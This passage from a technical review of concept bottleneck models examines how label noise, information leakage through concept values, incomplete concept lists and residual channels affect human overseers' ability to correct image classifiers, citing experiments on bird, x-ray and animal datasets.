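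These experiments suggest that corrections can repair much of the damage from moderate label noise. At 20% noise, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%. However, the simulated corrections used clean labels, which the model's developers did not have in this scenario. If a hospital's annotators get a fifth of the training labels wrong, the people who later correct the model may well make similar mistakes.

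Random flips are also fairly mild noise for f, because CUB has about 30 training photographs per species and independent mistakes largely cancel out. Mistakes that annotators share, such as calling every rufous belly red, would not cancel out. The model would learn the annotators' convention, and a birder who entered the proper colour would give f a value that meant something different in the training data.

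Better training can recover some of the lost performance. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual concept loss with one based on preference optimisation. Corrections then generally worked better at every noise level tested, most clearly on bird and face photographs. This makes a model less dependent on clean labels, but the test still needs a source of corrections.

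### When class-level labels are legitimate

Copying concept values from the class is reasonable if fixed criteria define the class. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) gives the example of playing cards. Every two of hearts has the concepts "two" and "hearts", so labelling the whole class at once introduces no errors. Correcting every concept identifies the card, as it should, and anyone who can see the card can make those corrections.

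Koh and colleagues expect CBMs to be useful in medicine partly because standard signs often define a diagnosis. That is a good reason to expect true concepts to lead to the right answer, but patients with the same diagnosis can still have different signs. Many diagnoses are more like poker hands, the other example in the 2024 paper. Many different sets of cards satisfy the fixed rules for a straight flush, so each hand needs its own labels. For birds, Koh and colleagues consider shared labels mostly accurate, with exceptions for sex, age and hidden parts. An overseer is likely to be needed most for the exceptions.

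### Questions to ask about an oracle

- Do its values describe this particular input, or only the class the input belongs to?
- Could a person who doesn't know the answer work out the same values from the same input?
- What does the program enter when the input doesn't show the concept?
- How much of the gain survives when the corrector makes as many mistakes as a real overseer would, especially on the concepts that the model also finds hard?
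- Did the people who labelled the training data use the concept names in the same way as the people who will make the corrections?

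## Testing for extra information in the concept values

An overseer can make a model's right answer wrong by entering a true concept value, even one that is plainly visible in the photograph. This happens when the model also uses the value being replaced to encode information other than the concept.

In an invented example, a model has one concept, "black wing", and classifies two equally common species that both have black wings. The encoder g outputs 0.95 for every bird of the first species and 0.80 for every bird of the second. Both values round to "present", so concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor f predicts the first species when the value is above 0.875 and the second when it is below, so task accuracy is also 100%. An overseer who reads the concept list sees a black wing correctly detected on every bird. But if the overseer sets the concept to its true value, 1, f predicts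 the first species for every bird, and task accuracy falls to 50%.

The wings don't distinguish these species. The encoder picked up some other difference between the birds and passed it on through the wing entry, an effect researchers call leakage.

Joint training encourages this leakage. The usual concept loss for a concept that is present is −ln(ĉ). If g gave every bird 0.95, the average concept loss would be 0.051. Giving half the birds 0.80 raises it by 0.086, to 0.137, but the task loss can then fall from 0.693, the loss for an even guess between two species, to almost zero. With the concept loss weighted at λ = 0.01, as in Koh and colleagues' joint bird model, the weighted concept loss rises by less than 0.001 while the task loss falls by nearly 0.7. This code stops lowering the total loss only when λ exceeds about 8. A finer code, such as 0.95 against 0.94, raises the concept loss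 much less and still works if f can magnify the difference. A larger λ therefore discourages leakage but doesn't rule it out.

### Two forms of leakage

Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Parisini and colleagues use it to define two forms of leakage. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the predicted value and Y the right answer.

Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y)

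Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)

In the example, identifying the species takes one bit of information. The true wing value contains none of it, because it is 1 for every bird, while the predicted value contains all of it. Information can also leak between concepts. Suppose wing colour and beak shape are unrelated in real birds, but g's "black wing" value is slightly higher when the beak is hooked. An overseer who corrects the wing value then also removes information about the beak that f was using.

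Comparing two totals can miss leakage, because g's mistakes lose information while leakage adds it. The rules of mutual information give

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y) = I(Ĉᵢ;Y | Cᵢ) − I(Cᵢ;Y | Ĉᵢ)

The first term on the right is the information the predicted value adds about the answer once the true value is known. The second is the information about the answer that the prediction has lost. The two terms can cancel, so an inaccurate encoder that leaks heavily can score zero. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids this by defining leakage as the information that soft values add about the answer once the hard values are known.

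### Models that do better than their concepts allow

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. They trained models on the knee x-rays with each of the ten clinical concepts in turn, and compared their errors with those of a predictor given the true value of the same concept. A single concept provides limited information about how severe the arthritis is, so a model that uses only that concept to predict severity should have about as much error as the predictor.

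| What predicts the grade | Error (RMSE) with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model's value for the tenth concept was almost enough on its own, giving an error of 0.44, against 0.80 for the true value. The sequential and independent models' errors were usually much closer to those for the true values, but for the sixth concept they were 0.61 and 0.65, against 0.70. The independent f was not trained on g's outputs, so it can't have learned a code. Perhaps g's graded estimate of the sixth concept follows the severity of the disease better than the annotators' coarse categories do.

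On CUB, Margeloiu and colleagues also compared the concepts that mattered to each model's answers with those that mattered to a predictor given true concepts. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. They concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that achieves the goals of CBMs. Even with independent training, g's value for wing pattern depended on the entire bird, and its value for leg colour did not depend on the leg. They suspect that the methods used to trace these dependencies may be unsuited to concepts, so these findings are weaker evidence than the x-ray errors.

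Mahinpei and colleagues showed that concept values can carry extra information even under sequential training, where g finishes training before any task labels are used. Their task was to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and they removed every four and five from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so f should have scored 50% if it had learned only from the concepts, but it scored 69%.

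A probability reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". A nine may look more like a four than a zero does, so the "four" value helps tell them apart even though neither digit is a four. g does this without being trained to. Any graded output retains some of the layout of the data, and f learns to use whatever in it predicts the answer.

The amount of extra information in the concept values depends on details that seem unrelated to the concepts. In an artificial task with three mutually exclusive concepts, the true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model reached 95.9% when g passed on raw scores and 89.5% when a squashing function kept them between 0 and 1. Both results were far better than the concepts could explain, and the difference between them came from the choice of output function.

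Missing concepts make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task whose answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated properties were positive, then left one property off the concept list. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true values of the two remaining concepts gave an AUC of 0.875, but a joint CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values predicted the missing property with an AUC of about 0.75, when it should have been 0.5. Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage as a way to make up for missing concepts, although it can fail on unfamiliar inputs. When an overseer corrects either listed concept, they also erase some of the model's information about the missing property, which they are never shown.

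### Why corrections then fail

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) connected leakage to corrections. In its example, cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but a joint model learns to rate "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and the reverse for dogs. Correcting "fur" to 1 is accurate for either animal, but it destroys the signal that distinguishes them.

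They trained several kinds of model on CUB and counted a concept list as right only if all 112 entries were right.

| Model | Whole list right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

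Soft models' success at naming species from wrong lists is not enough to show leakage, although Havasi and colleagues argue that only leakage can explain it. The independent model shows the same pattern, and its f learned from true values alone. A list with one wrong entry out of 112 is often still good enough to identify the bird. Comparing the rows gives more convincing evidence. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 left the lists about as accurate and added seven points of species accuracy. With λ at 0.01, the model almost never got a full list right but still named 82.1% of the birds correctly.

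The oracle then corrected the concepts on CUB and on a hospital task that predicts a warning score from patients' vital signs. The sequential and joint soft models quickly got worse, and still made mistakes with every concept corrected. The independent soft model and the hard models improved. Both tasks have concept lists that contain all the relevant information, so missing concepts can't explain the failure. Havasi and colleagues attribute it to the loss of leaked information. It could also be partly because f has never received exact zeros and ones. Their experiment doesn't separate the two causes, but either would be an equal problem for an overseer.

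The skin disease models of Shin and colleagues behaved similarly. With sequential and joint training, corrections raised the average error regardless of the order in which the oracle made them. The joint model already had a low error before any corrections. Shin and colleagues suggest that the list of 22 signs is too short and the dataset has peculiarities, so true values of 0 or 1 give f less information than the model's graded predictions did. They say this "can potentially correspond" to leakage, but they did not measure it. One could check by training an f on the true signs alone. If the joint model's uncorrected error is lower than that f can achieve, the model is using information beyond the 22 signs.

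### Scoring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turn their two definitions into scores that developers can compute without correcting any concepts. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more information each predicted concept has about the answer than the true concept does, averaged over the concepts. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for every pair of concepts. Both require the true concept values for a test set. Because predicted values are continuous, Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from a finite sample with the KSG estimator, which uses the distances between neighbouring data points.

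They then compared the scores with how models behaved under correction, and report that both scores strongly predict this behavior. A developer can therefore use the scores to pick out suspicious models, but not to replace an intervention experiment, because a pattern that holds across many models can fail for a particular one.

Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores in one training run on their robot task:

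| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The concept embedding model, which gives f a whole vector per concept, leaks about twice as much as the standard CBM. The energy-based model has a nearly perfect leakage score, but only because it predicts the robot's type from the picture and not from its concepts. Its concept values therefore don't need to carry extra information. This means a model can have a low leakage score even if an overseer's edits to its concepts have little effect on its predictions.

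### Hard concepts

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 is the most direct remedy for leakage. In the wing example, f would receive 1 for every bird, so its predictions would be no better than chance. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. A model using unrounded values still achieved high accuracy, which could only come from leakage. Rounding the values reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

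Rounding the concept values can lower accuracy. In the experiments of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, the joint model's accuracy on CUB dropped from 70.8% with soft concepts to 65.0% with hard ones, and on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, from 87.6% to 85.3%. With independent training on CUB, hard concepts did not reduce accuracy (64.4%, against 63.9% for soft), as we would expect if the soft joint model's lead came from leakage. The hard model of Havasi and colleagues did much better, at 79.5%, only about three points below their best soft model. But its f was a two-layer network, while the soft models had a linear one, and they trained it for two and a half times as many passes through the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding.

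Hard values may not stop leakage entirely either. If g and f learn together, g can learn to mark an absent concept as present because this helps f. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports an oracle impurity score, another measure of extra information inside individual concepts. On CUB, the soft joint model scored 4.69, the hard joint model 4.31 and the hard independent model 3.77. Rounding lowered the score less than training f separately did.

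A long list of hard concepts can also predict an answer even if none of the concepts means anything. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of digit images and used the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. They then trained models to tell odd digits from even.

| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
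| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The difference in accuracy between the columns is leakage. The accuracy in the hard column isn't strictly leakage, because the true labels of these concepts do contain the information the model uses. But it means that good accuracy through a hard bottleneck is no evidence that the concepts are relevant to the task. A concept list should at least give higher accuracy than an equally long list of random concepts.

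### Autoregressive concept predictors

Havasi and colleagues argue that hard models lose accuracy partly because g predicts each concept separately. A bird can't have both a solid and a striped wing pattern, but separate predictions may give each a probability of 0.5, and rounding or sampling then produces impossible lists. Their autoregressive model predicts the concepts one at a time, taking the earlier predictions into account. On CUB this raised the share of fully correct lists from 68.0% to 81.4% and species accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%, within a point of the best soft model. It also improved most when concepts were corrected.

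The bird result probably overstates how well the method works. All birds of a species share one concept list, so a model that has predicted the first few entries correctly can fill in the rest from lists memorized in training. The two accuracies, 81.4% and 81.7%, are almost the same, as they would be if predicting the list and predicting the species were one task. Gains were smaller on the hospital data, where lists vary from patient to patient: 41.0% of lists were correct instead of 38.7%, and 48.5% of warning scores instead of 46.6%.

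Corrections also work differently in this model. The program draws 200 possible concept lists that contain the corrected value and weights each one by how plausible the correction is given the input and the earlier entries. It then uses these weights to average f's outputs. Correcting one concept can therefore change the model's predictions for others, including ones it predicted earlier. This may save the overseer some work, but the overseer can no longer assume that an edit changes only the edited concept. Training is also slower, taking 173 seconds per pass through the hospital data, compared with 27 for the ordinary hard model.

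*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents models in which the designer specifies which concepts may affect which answers. For example, "T-shirt" can depend on the concept "tops" and not on every concept in the list. This stops irrelevant concepts from passing extra information to an answer, but a permitted concept with a soft value could still carry more information than its name suggests.

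### Training that penalises extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces the problem to standard training. The concept loss trains each unit to predict its concept, such as "black wing", but does not penalize the unit for containing other information. Although the layer has only 112 numbers, each can hold much more than a yes or a no. The paper adds a penalty that pushes each unit to keep only the information relevant to its own concept.

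*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a broader penalty. Its training objective rewards concepts that are informative about the answer and subtracts β × I(X;C), the information that the concept values retain about the input, with β set to 0.5. On CUB, this lowered the soft joint model's oracle impurity score from 4.69 to about 2.0 and raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. It lowered the hard independent model's score only from 3.77 to 3.58 at best. A second score, for impurity spread across the whole concept list, fell proportionally much less, from 66.3 to 62.3 in the soft joint model. Removing the most predictive half of the concepts before training raised the first score to about 13, even with the penalty.

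The paper reports that accuracy in the penalised models rises with each extra group of corrected concepts, while accuracy in the ordinary soft joint models dips sharply partway through the corrections. This is hard to reconcile with one of its tables, which gives a penalised soft joint model an average accuracy of 65.6% over the correction steps on CUB. That model starts at 72.7%, so its average couldn't be lower than that if its accuracy only rose. The two results may come from different training runs or calculations.

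It also isn't clear why the penalty works. In some cases, the ordinary CBMs retained less information about the input than the penalised ones, the opposite of what the penalty should produce. The paper attributes this to ordinary CBMs compressing indiscriminately and throwing away useful features. If that is right, the amount of retained information is not a good guide to leakage, and developers who use this method should measure leakage separately.

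### Whether a rising curve rules leakage out

Parisini and colleagues point out that poor results under correction reveal leakage, but good results don't rule it out. An intervention curve shows only the net change, so answers that become right when true values are substituted can hide others that become wrong because leaked information is lost.

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, the impurity scores of two models on CUB rank them in the reverse of the order their intervention curves suggest. A concept embedding model, whose developers trained it with corrections in mind, scores about 6.1 with the penalty, higher than the ordinary soft joint model's 4.69. Yet the paper includes the concept embedding model among those whose curves rise steadily, while the soft joint model is the one whose curve dips. Scores for such different designs may not be fully comparable.

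If accuracy falls as concepts are corrected, the corrections are doing harm. Leakage is the first explanation to test, but the cause could also be wing concepts wrongly marked zero because the wings are hidden, or an f that learned from noisy labels.

### Tests to run, and what counts as failure

Park uses two tests that need no estimate of mutual information. The first retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the answer. The second compares the model's accuracy when it uses its own concept values with its accuracy when it is given all the true ones. Park's latent class model showed no sign of leakage on either test, but the label-free CBM leaked strongly. Because the shuffling test retrains the model, it evaluates the training method rather than the particular model a hospital has bought.

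Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as the model's accuracy minus that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. A positive result proves that the concept values carry extra information. But on CUB, the species-level lists identify every bird, so the best possible predictor scores 100% and the measured leakage is zero for every model.

The most informative test for an overseer follows from the wing example. It uses only inputs for which every rounded concept is already right, and replaces the predicted values with the true ones. The overseer has corrected no mistakes, so any right answer that becomes wrong must be due to how f uses the numbers.

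| Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Confirm concepts that are already right, leaving hidden parts alone | Right answers become wrong |
| Train a flexible predictor on the true concepts and compare it with the model | The model is more accurate by more than the variation between training runs |
| Retrain with shuffled concept labels | Accuracy is above that of always giving the commonest answer |
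| Correct every concept | Accuracy is lower than with the model's own predictions |
| Compute CTL and ICL over several training runs | Scores are clearly higher than those of an independently trained model on the same data |
| Enter deliberately false values for important concepts | The answers hardly change, so low leakage scores mean nothing |

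## Checking what the concept list leaves out

Even when every value on a concept list is true, the list may not contain enough information to determine the answer. Suppose two species of gull differ only in leg colour, and the list has no entry for leg colour. Both species then have the same true values, so a strict CBM has to give both the same answer even after an overseer corrects every value. If the two species are equally common, the CBM misidentifies half of these gulls.

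Verghese and colleagues call a concept list incomplete when

H(Y|C) > 0

where Y is the right answer, C is the full list of true concept values, and H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the whole list. Espinosa Zarlenga uses a slightly different condition. A list is complete if the input X adds almost nothing about the answer once the concepts are known, so that I(Y;X|C) is close to zero. The two definitions differ by one term:

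H(Y|C) = I(Y;X|C) + H(Y|X,C)

The first term on the right is information that the photograph or x-ray contains but the concept list lacks. Adding concepts can reduce this term but not the second, which is the uncertainty that remains even with the full image, as when radiologists would disagree about a borderline grade.

### The ceiling on corrections

After a full correction, f in a strict CBM receives only C, so it can do no better than give the most common answer for each list of concept values. Further correction can't raise its accuracy beyond that. Shin and colleagues showed this with artificial data, hiding some of the concepts that the answer depends on. Correcting every concept that was not hidden brought the error to zero when none were hidden, but left it at about 13% when half were.

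The usual bird benchmark, CUB, can't show this problem, because the majority vote gives each species its own set of values for the 112 concepts. Researchers therefore delete concepts to make the task more realistic. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) kept seven of CUB's 28 concept groups, chosen at random. The 22 concepts in those groups describe things like bill shape and breast colour, but not wing colour. To estimate the accuracy ceiling for these concepts, they trained a small network on the true concept values alone, and it correctly identified 87.6% of the test birds. On AwA2, the set of animal photographs, they kept nine of 85 concepts, and the estimated ceiling was 76.4%.

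Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are usually incomplete outside benchmarks, because annotation is expensive and developers can't foresee every concept a task will need. A list without "scales", for example, makes it hard to recognise a reptile. Software can propose concepts automatically, but models built on such lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that these lists have gaps too.

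### Residual channels

A residual channel is a path from the input to the answer that bypasses the named concepts. In the hybrid model, it consists of unnamed units beside the concept values, so the prediction becomes

ŷ = f(ĉ, r)

where r is the list of unnamed values, which g also computes from the input. Some other models add the output of a separate predictor to the concept-based scores. A concept embedding model has no separate channel, but the vector it uses for each concept can carry similar extra information.

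Koh and colleagues warned that such a path may still carry an uncorrected version of a concept after the overseer corrects it. In an invented example, a brown bird sits in shadow, and the model wrongly predicts "black wing". One of the unnamed units also responds to dark wings. The "black wing" entry and the unnamed unit each add 2 points to the score for crow, and crow leads the right species by 3. When an overseer sets "black wing" to 0, crow loses 2 points but stays ahead by 1 because the unnamed unit still adds its 2. If all 4 points had come from the named entry, the same correction would have changed the answer.

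The overseer cannot complete the correction because no label links the unnamed unit to wings. Koh and colleagues suggested restricting the direct path during training, perhaps by penalizing it for carrying information about the listed concepts.

In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments on the 22-concept bird task, a hybrid model with a small unnamed channel still improved when the oracle corrected its concepts, while one with 500 unnamed units hardly responded. With the full list of 112 concepts, all the leaky models in the comparison improved, though some only slightly. A developer who tests a hybrid model only on the full list could miss this weak response to corrections.

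One recent design tries to update the unnamed values along with the concepts. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the raw scores of the concepts and of the unnamed units as one set of correlated variables with a joint normal distribution. When the oracle corrects every concept, the expected scores of the unnamed units become

μᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ (z꜀ − μ꜀)

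Here μᵣ and μ꜀ are the model's expected scores for the unnamed units and the concepts, z꜀ contains the corrected concept scores, and the two Σ terms describe how strongly the variables move together. If an unnamed unit is usually high when wings are black, correcting "black wing" to 0 also lowers that unit. Marcou and colleagues report that this model was more accurate on incomplete concept lists than the models they compared it with, and that corrections remained effective.

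This addresses the crow example only as far as the learned correlations hold. Correcting a concept doesn't change unnamed units that are unrelated to it, and units that closely follow the listed concepts add little information beyond them. The overseer also can't inspect the update, which may be wrong for an unusual bird.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage, accepting that f needs information from outside an incomplete concept list and aiming to let that information in without spoiling corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Verghese and colleagues write these conditions for a hybrid model as follows, where R stands for the unnamed units.

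Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

Localisation: I(Y;Ĉᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the unnamed units contain all the information about the answer that is in the input but missing from the true concepts. In the gull example, they would have to contain leg colour.

Localisation concerns where the model stores information about a listed concept. The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The right side is how much the true value of concept i adds about the answer once the other true values are known. The left side is how much the model's entry for concept i adds to the rest of what f receives. If the unnamed units held a second copy of "black wing", the named entry would add almost nothing and the left side would be too small. The condition formalises Koh and colleagues' worry about the direct path.

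To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the training loss:

L_int = the average task loss when every named concept has its true value

The complete objective is then

task loss + λ × concept loss + λ_int × L_int

For each training image, the program replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, leaves the unnamed units alone, runs f again and penalises a wrong answer. Independent training is the extreme case in which f learns only from true concepts. Adding this penalty to a concept embedding model lengthened training by only about 10%.

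The link to sufficiency follows from the definition of L_int. If f is flexible enough, and a correction replaces only the concept part of its input, the lowest value that L_int can reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can reduce the loss only by increasing the second term, which is the information about the answer that the unnamed units provide beyond what the true concepts provide.

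L_int does not directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to arise anyway, because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works. If the true value of "black wing" keeps appearing in the same entry, it is simpler for f to use that entry than for g to rebuild the value among the unnamed units. The paper supports this hypothesis about training with experiments but does not prove it. The two conditions also do not make a model controllable by themselves, since f might make no use of a perfectly localised concept, and Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do harm even when the conditions nearly hold.

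The results on the 22-concept bird task are strong. The table compares the hybrid model, which has 500 unnamed units and was trained with λ_int = 5, to an independent CBM, which has none. Concept AUC is the AUC of a model's concept predictions, averaged over the concepts.

| Model | Species accuracy without corrections | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with L_int | 73.31% | 93.65% |
| Independent CBM | 47.61% | 93.90% |

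The hybrid model's intervention curve also has the larger area under it. After several corrections, the hybrid model is more accurate than the independent CBM is after all of them. Espinosa Zarlenga found broadly similar results on other tasks. The important exception was AwA2 with nine concepts, where jointly trained CBMs without a residual channel lost accuracy under correction even when L_int was part of their training. These models store extra information in the concept values, so each correction erases some of it. Espinosa Zarlenga also tested models on scene photographs with only about 20 images per class, randomly switching off 75% of the unnamed units during training to stop the models from memorising the training images.

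### What the unnamed units contribute

Most of the hybrid model's lead of about 26 points comes from information that an overseer can neither read nor edit. A small part may arise because the independent f was trained on exact zeros and ones but receives g's predictions, which can fall anywhere in between. In the 2025 experiments, a jointly trained CBM with 22 concepts reached 56.5%, although some of that improvement is probably leakage too.

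The true values of 22 concepts are enough to name 87.6% of the birds, so the independent CBM's 47.61% accuracy must be low mainly because g gets listed concepts wrong. The unnamed units therefore probably help f work around those mistakes rather than supply the 90 concepts missing from the list. If so, the hybrid model often names the right species while showing the overseer wrong values for the listed concepts, and the list is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

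To check whether the hybrid model still uses the named concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga took each species' five largest weights in each model and counted how many belonged to the same concepts. This comparison is possible because both models have a linear f.

| Compared with an independent CBM | Shared entries among the top five |
|---|---|
| Hybrid with L_int | 4.31 |
| Another independent CBM, with a different random start | 4.45 |
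| Hybrid without L_int | 2.01 |

The most heavily weighted of the hybrid model's 522 entries were nearly always the same named concepts that the independent CBM relied on. The agreement also held for longer lists of top weights. This is good evidence that L_int makes f rely on the named concepts.

However, the comparison doesn't measure how much of the score comes from the unnamed units. Five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its entry. Named concepts lie between 0 and 1, while the unnamed units have no fixed range. A unit with values ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect.

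A more direct test would keep one bird's named concepts but replace its unnamed values with those from a bird of another species. If the model then usually predicted the second species, the overseer's list would have little effect on its answers. Developers could run this test on any hybrid model without extra annotations.

### What a rising curve proves

Espinosa Zarlenga also applied L_int to an ordinary network with no concept loss. During training, the program picked 22 units in the network's second-to-last layer and set them to the true concept values, as if they were concept predictions. No loss term required any of these units to predict a concept such as "black wing", but the network's accuracy rose as the oracle corrected more of them at test time.

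Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as support for the idea that L_int produces localisation. The 22 units came to track their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.79%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. MixCEM, a model from the 2025 paper that also trains f on true concepts, responded well to corrections when trained without any concept loss.

The experiment also shows that an intervention curve reveals little about g. L_int trains f to use true values that someone enters into particular units, and the curve measures how well f does this on new images. The curve can therefore rise even if the values the model shows before correction describe the bird poorly. The AUC of 80.79% is far below the hybrid model's 93.65%, so an overseer reading those 22 units would see many more false alarms and missed concepts. A person could use the units to enter what they know, but they would work much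 less well as a report of what the model had detected.

For oversight, what the concepts show people matters as much as their role as inputs to the model's answer. A hospital team can notice a wrong tumour stage only because the model displays the stage it actually predicted and used. Developers should therefore publish each concept's accuracy beside the intervention curve, and separately test how much the answer depends on each one.

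Espinosa Zarlenga responds to worries about hidden information by arguing that a partial explanation is still useful, since experts often explain their decisions only in part. When the concept list is incomplete, a leak-free model "at best, has the same power to partially explain its outputs" and is much less accurate than one that leaks, so Espinosa Zarlenga sees no good reason to prefer the leak-free model.

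The reply is persuasive about accuracy, but it confuses explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's answer. An incomplete list can't fully explain why a bird is a raven, but in a strict CBM with hard concepts it fully explains why the model answered "raven", because the same list always produces the same answer. Developers can work out in advance which species share a list and warn the overseer about them. In the hybrid model, two birds with identical lists can get different answers, and the overseer can't find out why.

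The hybrid model suits someone who wants the most correct answers on familiar images and can make only a few corrections. But someone who must justify each decision, or reverse it reliably, would give up some of that ability in return for those 26 points.

### Leakage poisoning

The balance changes when the images differ from those in training. In defending leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts concerns about such images as legitimate but treats them largely as a general problem of neural networks, and doesn't try to rebut them. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had already described a version of the problem in 2025, which they call leakage poisoning, that strict CBMs avoid.

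Correcting a concept in a strict CBM replaces the model's prediction with a constant. If the bird has a black wing, "black wing" is set to 1 whether the photograph is sharp or covered in specks. Once every concept has been corrected, a noisy photograph and a clean one of the same bird lead to the same answer.

In a hybrid model, the unnamed units keep the values that g computed from the noisy photograph. In a concept embedding model, a correction chooses between the "present" and "absent" vectors, but g computed both from the same photograph. If noise pushes these values outside the range of f's training inputs, f can make wrong predictions even when every named concept is right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted f's inputs and found that clean and noisy images still formed separate clusters after the oracle corrected every concept.

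They tested this by changing up to 10% of the colour values in each image to either the maximum or zero, which scatters bright and dark specks. The table shows accuracy on the 22-concept bird task. IntCEM is a concept embedding model whose training prepares it for corrections. The hybrid model here had 50 unnamed units and was trained without L_int.

| Model | Clean, none corrected | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, none corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
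|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 56.5% | 79.6% | 5.4% | 79.6% |
| Hybrid | 72.1% | 87.5% | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4% | 92.1% | 6.8% | 44.6% |
| IntCEM | 72.6% | 96.1% | 8.0% | 78.0% |
| MixCEM | 74.6% | 96.6% | 11.6% | 90.4% |

On clean images, the hybrid model is more accurate than the standard CBM both before and after correction. On noisy images, it classifies fewer than a quarter of the birds correctly even when the oracle supplies all 22 true concepts. A small network given only those 22 values classifies 87.6% correctly, so in that case an overseer who had filled in the whole list would get far better results from the small network than from the hybrid model.

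A complete list doesn't always prevent this. On AwA2 with all 85 concepts, which identify every animal, the fully corrected concept embedding model got only 44.8% of noisy images right, compared with 99.5% for the standard CBM and 99.3% for the hybrid model. With nine concepts, the hybrid model's accuracy was 28.6%, compared with 69.6% for the standard CBM.

The noise in this test is severe enough to leave every model in the table nearly useless before correction, and a hospital would probably notice a scanner that had this effect. But people also want an overseer for cases like this, because a person may still be able to read a picture that confuses the network. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of an expert helping a model with a noisy but readable x-ray.

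Bounded intervenability is a proposed minimum standard for such cases. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only those concepts. Developers can estimate this bound by training a small network on true concept values and hiding some of them at random, so that it can predict from any subset. A model that falls below the bound is not making full use of the overseer's corrections.

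### How MixCEM limits the damage

MixCEM, short for Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model, tries to use extra information only when the image looks familiar. It gives each concept two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", which are the same for every image. It then adds an image-specific part to each:

vector for concept i = fixed vector + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) × image-specific part

Here p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept, and H is its entropy in bits, which ranges from 0 when the prediction is certain to 1 when the probability is 0.5. The model keeps about 92% of the image-specific part at a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose entropy as the signal because noisy images made the concept predictions noticeably less certain.

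Training also rewards f for predicting the correct species from only the fixed vectors and the true concepts, and randomly drops image-specific parts so that f learns to work without them. In most of the experiments, a final step adjusts the concept probabilities on held-out data, because an overconfident model would let too much of the image-specific parts through.

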